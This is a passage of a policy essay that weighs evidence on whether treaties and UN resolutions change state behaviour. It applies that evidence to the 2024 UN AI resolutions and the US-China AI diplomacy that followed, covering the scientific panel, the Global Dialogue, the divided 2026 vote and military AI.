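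The climate record supports the first-step view, because a resolution that Malta sponsored alone helped to start institutions that have lasted almost four decades. The largest states have always been free to leave those institutions, and the same freedom would do more damage to an agreement on AI. Europe's emissions cuts still help the climate after the US has left, but if either the US or China abandoned a limit on training advanced models, the other would have a strong reason to abandon it too, and the danger could return in full.

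## Whether agreements change conduct or only record it

If the Clean Power Plan had taken effect, many people would have credited it with the emissions cuts that American power plants made without it. People could make the same mistake about the arms control and biosafety histories, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the agreements. Researchers try to avoid this mistake by using statistics to compare signatories with non-signatories across many countries.

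The main obstacle to telling whether agreements change conduct is the selection effect. States mainly sign agreements to do what they already intended, so signing can seem to cause conduct that would have happened anyway.

### Why good compliance can mislead

By the mid-1990s a group of scholars had noticed that states mostly keep their treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violations, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied with an analogy. A school board member who supports cutting orchestra rehearsals counts the wrong notes at concerts, finds no more than in a district that kept its rehearsals, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music, just as states may keep their treaties because those treaties require little change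 in conduct.

Downs and colleagues therefore judge a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose one treaty requires a 2% cut in something harmful and every state makes it, while another requires 30% and states manage only 20%. States comply fully with the first treaty, but the second produces a cut ten times as large.

Their evidence comes from well-known agreements. SALT II allowed the two superpowers' nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%, roughly what both were planning. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and its parties broke it repeatedly. For example, two American aircraft carriers each weighed nearly 36,000 tons, when the limit was 33,000.

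A simple model of trade shows why deeper treaties need more enforcement. Two countries that start with tariffs of 100% can sustain a 5% reduction if each threatens to retaliate against cheating for two rounds. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so the threatened retaliation has to last longer. Even a threat of permanent retaliation supports a reduction of only about 37%.

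This approach is weak because measuring an agreement's depth requires guessing what states would have done without it. Downs and colleagues admit that their estimates are crude. The START treaty is one of the cases that fit their argument worst, because it cut strategic warheads by about 40% with no provision for enforcement. They suspect that political change in Moscow explains the cut. That may be right, but it also lets them discount the case.

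### Four analyses of one promise

In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found an unusually clean way to test whether agreements change conduct. Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty, members can promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. Signing is voluntary and permanent, and the IMF neither directly rewards members for signing nor punishes them for refusing. In yearly records for up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, signatories were much less likely to impose restrictions than nonsignatories in similar economic circumstances. Simmons concluded that the promise constrained them.

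Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reexamined the same data. Signatories had restrictions in 26% of the yearly records, compared with 76% for nonsignatories. But among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they signed. The IMF usually urged members to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions.

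Simmons had allowed for differences between countries that she could measure, such as economic growth, but Von Stein worried about differences that nobody can measure directly, such as how much a government wants an open economy. Suppose 100 governments want open economies and restrict payments 20% of the time, while another 100 don't and restrict payments 80% of the time. Suppose also that signing a treaty doesn't change how either group behaves. If 80 of the first group and 20 of the second sign, signatories will restrict payments 32% of the time and nonsignatories 68%, so the treaty will wrongly appear to reduce restrictions by 36 percentage points.

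Von Stein's correction infers the hidden motive from countries that don't behave as predicted. One equation uses measurable facts to predict which countries will sign. A country that signs when the equation makes this unlikely probably has some hidden reason. Two more equations predict which countries will impose restrictions, one for signatories and one for nonsignatories. If the unexpected signatories also impose fewer restrictions than predicted, the same hidden reason probably explains both. The model estimates the correlation between the two kinds of deviation (−0.53 for signatories, on a scale from −1 to 1) and removes that part from the treaty's apparent effect.

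"Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?" (von Stein, 2005) concludes that Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement mostly screened governments rather than changing their conduct. Governments had to make the difficult reforms before signing, so a signature showed markets which ones were serious.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied in the same journal issue that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. A government that signs sincerely may later be tempted to break its commitment, but keep it because it gave its word. Governments might also remove restrictions early because they intend to sign, in which case the treaty would have partly caused the earlier fall. Von Stein had anticipated this point, arguing that a government protecting its reputation would be unlikely to bring restrictions back after signing, yet some did.

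Simmons and Hopkins also found a technical fault in von Stein's first equation. It included a marker for the years after signing, which reveals whether a country has signed, and a model of this type can't produce reliable estimates with that marker. When they removed her correction for hidden motives, the estimated effect in the first year rose only from about 10 points to 14. Most of the disagreement came from other choices, especially how each side accounted for the time since a country's last restriction.

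They used matching instead. For each of 66 countries that signed, they looked for a close match among those that didn't, with the same record of restrictions over four years and a similar economy. They judged political will by signs such as openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system. They found matches for 42 to 47 of the countries.

Matching works only if no important hidden difference remains. In *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) tested matching on simulated data with a hidden cause, and its estimates missed the true effect by 41% to 145%. They then reanalysed Article VIII with a model that allows for hidden causes, as von Stein's does, but makes looser assumptions about how they work. Their model still assumes that regional norms affect a country's currency policy only by leading it to sign, which is doubtful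 because a government could copy its neighbours without signing anything.

| Analysis | Treatment of hidden motives | How much signing lowered the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons (2000) | No correction | Up to 27 points |
| von Stein | Inferred from surprises | 13 points in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, then almost nothing |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Approximated by signs of political will | 24 points in the year after signing, with a 95% interval of 4 to 43 |
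| Braumoeller and colleagues | Inferred, with looser assumptions | 6 points for signatories, lasting about a decade; 10.5 for nonsignatories, had they signed |

The last analysis partly supports both sides, and a modest effect seems most likely. But the estimates vary widely even for a single clear promise with thirty years of records, so confident claims about vaguer promises would be hard to justify.

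### Human rights treaties

Article VIII can help a government attract trade and investment. A repressive government gains much less from complying with a human rights treaty, and other countries lose little if it violates the treaty.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, analysed repression by governments around the world from 1976 to 1999. They found that governments often ratified human rights treaties for show, and that some then behaved worse. They called this a "paradox of empty promises" because the growing legitimacy of human rights also helped campaigners improve governments' conduct.

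The data are a weak point in this field. Researchers usually score repression from annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department. In 2014 the political scientist Christopher Fariss argued that these reports had become stricter over time, which would make real improvement look like no change.

Simmons disputed the pessimists' view in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), arguing that treaties work mainly through people inside a country, who use them to put issues on the national agenda, win court cases and build movements. The effects were strongest in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships, where people had both a reason to demand rights and some chance of winning them. To deal with selection, she looked for factors that affect ratification but not conduct, such as how hard it is to ratify a treaty under a country's constitution. Such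 factors are hard to find, and a poor one can bias the result.

Protest also makes the effect of treaties harder to measure. In *Human rights treaties benefit the world's most oppressed* (2019), a Vanderbilt University press release, the political scientist Emily Ritter says that treaties reduce repression but increase protest, because people expect their leader to hold back. More protests mean more occasions for violence, so a simple count of abuses could hide some of the benefit. K4D's *Drivers of Compliance with International Human Rights Treaties* (2021), an evidence review, found that case studies tend to be more positive but less systematic than large statistical studies.

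### Combining 224 studies

Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a much broader synthesis in 2022. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties, as Hoffman recounts in an article for Democracy Without Borders. They combined the results of the 82 better studies. Only trade and finance treaties consistently did what governments intended. The team found that treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall.

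Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that, outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice associated with better results, unlike procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency. Treaties negotiated through UN agencies had no measurable effect, while those from economic organisations did. Effects also seemed to shrink as the number of negotiating countries grew.

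The team's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, already included these comparisons by policy area, enforcement and number of countries, so the team didn't choose them after seeing the results. The findings also fit the argument about depth, since trade partners can retaliate by raising tariffs.

But a treaty with no measurable effect may still have had some effect. To compare research on tariffs with research on torture, the study converted each result into a z-score, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). A precise study of a small effect can therefore score higher than an imprecise study of a large one. Trade statistics are plentiful, so trade treaties may look more effective partly because their effects are easier to detect.

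Combining studies doesn't remove their selection effects either. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results of the treaties studied and was associated with increases in child labour. Almost every country has ratified it, so researchers have hardly any countries that haven't ratified it to compare with those that have.

### Counting the resolutions that lead to treaties

None of these studies tracks how many nonbinding Assembly resolutions lead to treaties. That would take a base-rate study with a set of resolutions, an outcome to measure, a waiting period and a comparison group.

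Researchers would have to choose the resolutions by their texts alone, not by what followed. They could include every resolution since 1946 in which the Assembly either called on states to limit an activity or set out principles for a new danger or technology. They should count only the first in each series, because the Assembly repeats many texts every year. They should also leave out resolutions that commend a finished treaty, such as the 1971 resolution on biological weapons.

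Researchers could count a resolution as successful if a treaty on the same subject as the resolution is in force and includes the states doing most of the activity. This would exclude the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Researchers should also record the level of follow-through, because counting only treaties would miss the permanent UN forum on cybersecurity.

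Twenty years is a reasonable waiting period, but resolutions adopted after 2006 haven't had that long. Researchers can include them without counting them as failures by calculating, for each year after adoption, what share of the resolutions still without a treaty gained one. If that share were 2% every year, about a third of resolutions would have led to a treaty after twenty years, but only about 5% after two and a half. On those invented numbers, the lack of an AI treaty by December 2026 would be hardly any evidence against the first-step view.

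The hardest part is choosing a comparison group, which should consist of subjects that governments cared about just as much but on which the Assembly passed no resolution, perhaps because the sponsors withdrew their draft or lost the vote. Following Simmons and Hopkins, researchers could pair each resolution with one of these subjects that had attracted similar attention in speeches, national laws and scientific reports over the previous four years. If treaties followed equally often in both groups, the resolutions probably made little difference.

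Existing data on UN sponsorship would help researchers find cases of reciprocal co-sponsorship, but there may be too few for even a good study to reveal much. Suppose 300 resolutions qualify and 20 of them involved reciprocal co-sponsorship by rival powers. If 30% of those 20 led to treaties, against 20% of the rest, the margin of error on the difference would be about 21 percentage points either way, so researchers couldn't distinguish a real 10-point advantage from chance.

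### Two states and two texts

If the United States or China does what the General Assembly encouraged in 2024, that alone is poor evidence that the resolutions worked. As with Article VIII, the conduct came before the agreement. Biden's executive order already covered several of the same measures five months before the American-led resolution passed.

Co-sponsorship is also a weaker screen than Article VIII was, because a government doesn't have to change anything at home before it adds its name.

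The argument that treaties constrain governments applies only partly to UN resolutions. Simmons and Hopkins expect a treaty to bind a government more than an ordinary announcement does, because ratification requires political support at home and breaking a treaty violates a basic principle of international law. Neither reason applies to a resolution. If Article VIII had a modest effect, a vaguer, nonbinding text probably has a smaller one.

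Hoffman also found, however, that studies found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than legal obligation does. If so, soft law could share some of the benefit. But governments that change their conduct shortly before they sign would produce the same pattern, so the finding only weakly supports the first-step view.

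Averages over a hundred countries also reveal little about the United States and China, which are both unusual. The United States accepted Article VIII in 1946, long before Simmons's data begin, and China accepted it in December 1996, a year before the data end. The data therefore allow almost no comparison of either country's behavior before and after its promise.

Researchers could compare India, which co-sponsored only the American-led text, with similar countries that co-sponsored both. They cannot do the same for the United States or China, because no third country with comparable AI companies and computing power declined to co-sponsor. They can only compare each government's conduct with its own earlier plans, so the most useful evidence would be something that Washington or Beijing had intended to do with AI and then gave up.

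## What the UN track produced after 2024

The General Assembly created a scientific panel and a yearly conference on AI, and China offered training to officials from poorer countries. The United States, which had led the first AI resolution, voted against several later texts. Nothing the UN did about AI between September 2024 and early December 2026 required Washington or Beijing to drop anything it had planned.

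The table shows each outcome's level of follow-through and an estimate of how much the 2024 resolutions contributed to it. "Eased" means the outcome would probably have happened without them, but with more difficulty.

| Date | Outcome | Level | Role of the 2024 resolutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | 1, with a promise of 2 | Mostly just came first |
| From September 2024 | China's training plan and group of friends | 2, and some of 3 for the countries it helps | Eased it |
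| September 2024 | US partnership with AI companies | 3 promised, for the countries it would help | Eased it at most |
| July 2025 | China proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization | 1, until it has members and staff | Came first |
| August 2025 | Resolution 79/325 sets up the panel and the Dialogue | 2 | Eased it slightly |
| February 2026 | Assembly appoints the panel | 2 | Came first |
| July 2026 | First Global Dialogue and first panel report | 2 | Supplied some of the agenda |
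| August 2026 | International day for trustworthy AI | 1 | Supplied its name |
| November 2026 | Committee approves a Russian draft on AI | 1 | Supplied some of its wording |

### The Global Digital Compact

Governments adopted the Compact without a vote on 22 September 2024, as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader declaration. The Compact is nonbinding, and AI is one of its five subjects. Governments promised to set up an independent scientific panel on AI and to start a global dialogue on how to govern the technology, but left the details to later talks. These were only promises, but they gave diplomats a specific task, which neither of the 2024 resolutions had done.

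The American-led resolution probably came too late to have much influence on the Compact, which American officials had hoped it would guide. The first draft of the Compact came out on 1 April 2024, eleven days after the Assembly adopted the resolution, and it already proposed both the panel and the dialogue. The Secretary-General had set up his advisory body on AI in October 2023, before the US had tabled anything. The resolution may have given negotiators agreed phrases to borrow, but the Compact would almost certainly have covered AI without it.

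Demand from countries outside the main AI governance groups is a better explanation. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) cites the advisory body's finding that 118 of the UN's 193 members had no part in seven prominent AI governance initiatives. Those governments wanted a forum that would admit them, regardless of relations between the US and China.

The advisory body's final report proposed a panel, a policy dialogue, a technical standards exchange, a training network, a fund, a data framework, and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. Governments included the panel and the dialogue in the Compact. In response to the fund proposal, they asked the Secretary-General to suggest voluntary ways of raising money. The panel and the dialogue cost little, and neither obliges a government to hand over anything.

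### Help for poorer countries

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced an AI capacity-building plan at the UN on 25 September 2024, and Beijing presented it as a way to carry out the Chinese-led resolution. Under the plan, China promised ten training courses and workshops for developing countries by the end of 2025. In December 2024, China and Zambia launched a UN "group of friends", an informal group of states that meet to promote a cause, on AI capacity-building.

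The plan set a target for the number of courses but not for trainees or funding, so its size is hard to judge. If each of the ten courses took 40 people, China would have trained 400, or about three for every developing country. That would be useful to a small ministry where nobody understands AI, but it would cost China very little.

This programme has the clearest link to a 2024 resolution of anything in the table. But Beijing wrote that resolution, so it can't have persuaded Beijing to start helping. Both probably came from the same policy, and the resolution let China present its own programme as something the UN wanted. American co-sponsorship made no practical difference, because the text would have passed without it.

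The United States made its own offer in the same week. On 23 September 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Together they promised more than $100 million, much of it from the companies, for computing access, training and local data in developing countries.

Four months later the Trump administration froze most foreign aid, and by July 2025 it had closed USAID, the agency that had written the government's guide to using AI in development. It is unclear how much of the promised money reached its intended recipients. The companies could still keep their part of the promise on their own, but a government such as Zambia's could no longer count on the United States for the rest.

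On paper, both programmes reach the third level for the countries that receive help. But the United States and China exchanged no money or information with each other, and there is no sign that they pooled any courses. They announced separate programmes for the same audience two days apart, as we would expect from rivals competing for influence, though that audience still benefited while the competition lasted.

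The safety provisions of the American-led resolution led even less directly to joint work. In November 2024 the US hosted the first meeting of a network of government institutes that test AI systems and share information about risks. The founding members were the US, eight other countries and the European Union, but not China. The network was separate from the UN.

### Setting up the panel and the Dialogue

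Spain and Costa Rica led the talks on how the panel and the Dialogue would work, and the Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. Neither the United States nor China was the lead sponsor. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 (the main bloc of developing countries) and China, said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility". The European Union welcomed the consensus as a strong signal that the UN was still relevant, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

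At the same meeting, the American delegate called for a vote on a routine text about UN cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. The US lost 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions. So the Trump administration was willing to oppose a text alone, but chose not to do so over AI.

Four weeks later, on 24 September, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. His statement suggests that the US position four weeks earlier was not quiet support. The day before he spoke, President Trump had offered the General Assembly an AI system to help verify the ban on biological weapons. The administration was apparently willing to use AI to enforce a treaty but opposed letting a UN body police the technology.

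The new bodies fell far short of centralized control. The panel reviews existing research once a year. The Dialogue is a two-day meeting, with the first two scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can inspect a laboratory, demand a document or give a government orders. Washington may have been objecting to what they could become, which is a reasonable worry if the first-step view is right.

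The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the event's official site, traces the Dialogue to the Compact and the Assembly's later decision, and leaves out the 2024 resolutions. But the agenda reflects both resolutions. One of its themes is "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI", the American phrase of 2023. Another covers open-source software, open models, and gaps in skills and computing, which were the subject of China's resolution. A diplomat planning the meeting could take both headings from texts that every government had already allowed to pass, and this is the best evidence that the resolutions made anything easier.

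### The American vote against the panel

On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members, whom Secretary-General António Guterres had picked from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and the appointments passed 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The Associated Press's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Guterres calling the decision a foundational step towards a global scientific understanding of AI.

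According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the organisation to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also said that technologies like AI would determine economic and strategic competition in this century. That last point is probably more important, because a government that expects AI to determine who leads the world has a motive to keep others out of its decisions, and would have the same motive to resist a treaty.

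She was objecting to bodies that her own government had allowed the Assembly to create six months earlier. The US wasn't rejecting UN appointments in general. At the start of the same meeting, the Assembly had appointed an American, without a vote, to the unit that inspects the UN's administration.

China supported the panel and asked it to make capacity-building a "core issue". That fits the programme China has promoted since 2023, and it would steer the panel towards the needs of developing countries and away from, say, dangerous abilities in Chinese models. A panel that reviews published research can't force a Chinese company to reveal anything, so Beijing risked about as little by supporting it as by co-sponsoring a resolution. The contrast with Washington made China look like the more cooperative of the two powers, but this gives little indication of whether it would accept limits.

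Other countries had narrower doubts. Ukraine supported the panel's creation but abstained from the vote on its list of nominees, because it believed Russia's nominee helped manage a large state-owned bank. Britain urged the members to publish how they would weigh evidence and settle disagreements. Both were worried about the panel's independence, which matters a lot because its influence depends entirely on whether people believe it.

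### The first Dialogue in Geneva

The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue opened, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). Its 40 experts finished the report in three months, whereas the climate panel takes years to complete a full assessment.

eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists a one-hour plenary presentation of the report after the opening ceremony, followed by two hours of government statements, an hour for companies, academics and campaigners, and thematic sessions in the afternoon. Government delegates therefore had less than a week to read the report and very little time to question its authors in plenary.

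Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that participants called for an inclusive system of governance and a move from abstract ethics to practical measures. Guterres said that any future agreement must be "worthy of global trust" and put safety first, especially for children. Nobody was negotiating such an agreement in Geneva. In a press appearance at the opening, one of the organisers was encouraged that this was only the first Dialogue and that a second would follow in New York (UN Transcripts, *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

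This is solid second-level follow-through, since the body exists, has met and has a date for its next meeting. It doesn't reach the third level, because the Assembly asked the panel to synthesise existing research, so no government had to disclose a test result or an accident it would rather have kept private. Two days of speeches open to 193 states are also a poor substitute for regular meetings between the American and Chinese officials who handle AI.

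The Dialogue came as interest in AI was growing rapidly. In the Assembly's general debate that September, 128 of 194 delegations spoke about AI, compared with five four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). More mentioned AI than climate change or human rights. Attention doesn't always make agreement easier, though, since few governments had a reason to object to a paragraph on AI when few cared about it.

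### A Chinese organisation and a request that both declined

China also began trying to build an AI institution outside the General Assembly. On 26 July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai, and the Chinese government suggested basing it there. Three days earlier the White House had published an AI action plan with a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Both moves strongly suggest that the two governments were competing for influence over these institutions.

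According to Mills, the organisation is meant to coordinate policy and help developing countries build skills. In December 2026 Mills still described it as a Chinese proposal, and it is unclear how many governments have formally joined. If it opens with a staff and a budget, it will count as second-level follow-through, but its membership will be more informative than its existence. If only China and countries that want its help join, it would be a group led by a rival patron. It would be a real surprise if the United States or several of its close allies joined.

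Neither 2024 resolution called for such an organisation. Xi Jinping's initiative had already proposed talks on a new international institution in October 2023, before either resolution was adopted. China has kept adding to this programme. Mills reports that in October 2026 it issued a "Xiong'an Vision", which calls for rules centred on the UN and more open-source cooperation with developing countries. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) also finds that the two countries are moving further apart.

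In September 2026, Finland and Norway led a declaration by 22 countries at the UN that called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI systems before release. It also raised the possibility of an oversight body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Mills reports that the United States, China and Britain declined to sign.

The declaration was a better test of the two governments than anything in 2024. Both had sponsored the American-led resolution, which encouraged testing before deployment "where appropriate". The declaration called for that testing to be mandatory. It was nonbinding, so signing it would have created no immediate obligation, but both refused. This suggests that they saw mandatory testing as a demand they might one day have to meet.

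The refusals may have more innocent explanations. Large powers often dislike signing texts that smaller ones have written without them, and Britain did not join either, though it has done more than most countries to test advanced models. A government could also favour compulsory testing at home while opposing an international inspectorate. The refusals are therefore fairly good evidence that neither power wanted this package, but weaker evidence that they would refuse every form of compulsory testing.

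The least demanding part of the American-led resolution fared better. On 31 August 2026 the Assembly adopted a text from Tajikistan that makes 31 August the International Day of Safe, Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, starting in 2027, according to International Diplomat's *Adoption by the United Nations General Assembly of the Resolution* (2026). The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" came from an order by President Biden that his successor had revoked more than a year and a half earlier.

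### The divided vote of November 2026

In late November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) attributes these figures to the UN's press release, while Russian outlets reported 42 abstentions. All UN members sit on the committee, but the drafts it approves still need to be adopted by the full Assembly. The Assembly was due to consider this one in December and had apparently not done so by the start of that month.

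The text had 13 points and supported the panel and the Dialogue. It also affirmed a central coordinating role for the UN in the global discussion of AI and stressed technology transfer, digital sovereignty, and cultural and linguistic diversity, according to RAPSI (2026), a Russian legal news agency. Military uses were outside its scope, as they had been in 2024.

Russia's co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). China was not one of them, and press reports of the vote don't record how it voted. It had good reasons to vote in favour, since the draft covered several of its favourite subjects. But it evidently didn't want to co-sponsor the draft, although it had been willing to co-sponsor an American one two years earlier.

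One sentence in the draft called on states to respect, protect and promote human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems, in nearly the same words as paragraph 5 of the American-led resolution. Russia, which never co-sponsored that resolution, was now using its words, and the United States was voting against the text that contained them. Shared vocabulary had spread, as the first-step view predicts, but it had not brought the governments closer.

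The American delegate opposed the draft, saying it favoured particular technologies over others. On the European Union's behalf, Ireland objected that the text was out of line with something governments had already promised, and that it tried to steer a separate UN process on digital policy before talks there had properly started. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Britain said the vote itself showed that the text lacked consensus. Japan, Switzerland, Norway and Paraguay also voted against.

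Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said his delegation had tried to address such complaints. By his account, other governments had accused Russia of creating a parallel negotiation, quoting selectively from the Dialogue co-chairs' summary, and paying too much attention to open-source technology. He said Russia had removed the most contentious passages and hadn't set out to split the consensus on AI. In his view, Western governments really objected to the priority on developing countries and to the concern about a few companies and states controlling the technology.

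Some countries that didn't oppose the text also had doubts. Mexico voted for it but asked everyone to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Cuba, by contrast, supported it, arguing that developing countries should help make the rules.

### Why the consensus ended

The obvious explanation is that Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden. The votes on military AI strongly support this, because the subject stayed much the same while the administration changed. In 2024 a committee approved a draft resolution on military AI by 165 votes to 2 (Russia and North Korea), with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The US voted for that resolution but against a similar one in 2025, alongside Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's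 *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The US delegation warned of "centralized control over a critical technology", much as Kratsios had.

The new administration also forced votes on subjects that have nothing to do with AI. In November 2025, according to a United Nations record, even a text on consumer product safety went to a vote, and it passed by 171 to 2, with 1 abstention. A year later the Second Committee voted on nine of the twelve drafts in one batch, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026), and on twelve of the thirteen in the batch that included the Russian text. Across the two batches, 21 of 25 drafts (84%) went to a vote. If five out of six development texts now go to a vote, we can learn almost nothing about AI from the fact that an AI text did too.

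The size of the opposition is much more informative. On the day it voted on the AI draft, the committee also approved a text on trade by 134 votes to 3 and one on sand and dust storms by 179 to 3. The US was in a tiny minority on those two texts, but 56 other governments sided with it on AI.

| Decision on AI | US administration | Who led it | Result | US position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | Biden | United States | No vote | Lead sponsor |
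| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | Biden | China | No vote | Co-sponsor |
| Military AI, in committee, 2024 | Biden | Netherlands and South Korea | 165–2, 6 abstentions | In favour |
| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Trump | Spain and Costa Rica | No vote | Let it pass |
| Panel members, February 2026 | Trump | Secretary-General's list | 117–2, 2 abstentions | Against |
| Russian draft, in committee, November 2026 | Trump | Russia | 79–57, 47 abstentions | Against |

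Over the last three decisions, the number of governments voting no rose from none to 2 to 57. A change of president can't explain the rise, because the same American administration was in office for all three. Europe hadn't turned against the UN's work on AI either. In February the European Union welcomed the panel in a statement that Canada, Australia, Norway and Switzerland joined. Nine months later, all of them voted against a draft meant to support the panel, so they must have objected to something about the draft itself.

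(Turnout exaggerates the fall in support a little. Only 121 governments voted in February, when the outcome was certain, and 183 took part in November. Measured against those totals, the share in favour dropped from 97% to 43%, which is still a collapse.)

It is harder to say how much of the opposition was about wording and how much was about Russia. The Chinese-led resolution of 2024, which the US and many of its allies co-sponsored or let through, had already included technology transfer, a coordinating role for the UN and approval of open models in some form. But it limited technology transfer to mutually agreed terms and the UN's coordinating role to development cooperation. Western governments would have found a broader claim about the UN's role in AI itself harder to accept, whoever made it.

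They also had a reason to deny Russia a diplomatic success while its war in Ukraine continued, although none of them cited this in the committee. A country such as Brazil could test the two explanations by introducing nearly the same text. If the 57 then fell to a handful, that would show that Russia's sponsorship had been the problem.

The US change of government most likely ended the habit of adopting AI texts without a vote, while the deep split was most likely a reaction to the November draft and to Russia as its sponsor. A Democratic administration would probably not have demanded a vote on the panel in February, but it might well have joined its allies in voting against the November draft.

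The abstentions point to a problem that neither explanation covers. Zambia was one of only four countries to sponsor both AI drafts as tabled in 2024, and it had helped China launch the group of friends on capacity-building. But it abstained in November 2026 because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue.

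## What Washington and Beijing did outside the UN

In September 2026, seven months after the United States voted against the members of the UN's AI panel, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI and a line for warning each other about serious incidents. A government that used the line to admit an embarrassing failure would concede more than either has conceded on AI at the UN. The two governments were already arranging to talk about AI before the Assembly adopted either of the 2024 resolutions, so the agreement is not clear evidence for the view that the resolutions were a first step.

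### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed at a summit in California in November 2023 that their officials would meet to discuss AI. The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, about eight weeks after the American-led resolution passed and seven weeks before the Chinese-led one. The American delegation came from the White House and the State Department, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese one. The two sides issued no joint statement. Afterwards Washington said it had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry.

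The two presidents had arranged the meeting four months before the first resolution passed, so the resolutions can't have caused it. The meeting may have made it easier for the United States to co-sponsor China's text in July. No second meeting followed before Biden left office, which counts against the idea that negotiating and co-sponsoring the resolutions would make contact routine.

Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time China had said this jointly with the United States. But neither government was known to be planning to let a machine launch its missiles, and neither offered the other a way to verify compliance. The commitment would also still be met if a president had six minutes to accept or reject a computer's report of incoming missiles, because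 the president would formally control the decision.

The United States wanted this commitment for reasons largely unrelated to the General Assembly, whose two AI resolutions exclude military uses. It had made a similar promise with Britain and France in 2022, and on 2 May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to match it.

Even so, the White House did connect the resolutions to what the leaders agreed in Lima. In its readout of the meeting, it said the two presidents were building on the Geneva dialogue and on "co-sponsorship of each other's resolutions" when they affirmed the need to address AI risks and improve safety. This is the best evidence that officials saw the co-sponsorship as a step towards further cooperation, but it is not very strong, because an administration with two months left had good reason to present its dealings with Beijing as a series of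 successes. The White House also mentioned the co-sponsorship in a general sentence about AI safety, separate from the sentence on the nuclear commitment.

### Military AI

Washington and Beijing have seldom taken the same position on military AI, and sometimes the position they shared was a refusal. Both voted for the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on the subject. A year later the United States, unlike China, voted against the next version.

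The American record on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, is similar. The United States voted for a December 2024 Assembly resolution calling for more talks on these weapons, which passed by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions, but voted against the 2025 resolution. China abstained when the Assembly first took up the subject in 2023. Beijing says it supports a ban, but only on weapons that meet a list of conditions, including that nobody can stop them once they have started. Few armies would want a weapon like that, so the ban would hardly restrict China.

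In 2025 the Assembly also adopted its first resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States voted against it, a year after Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

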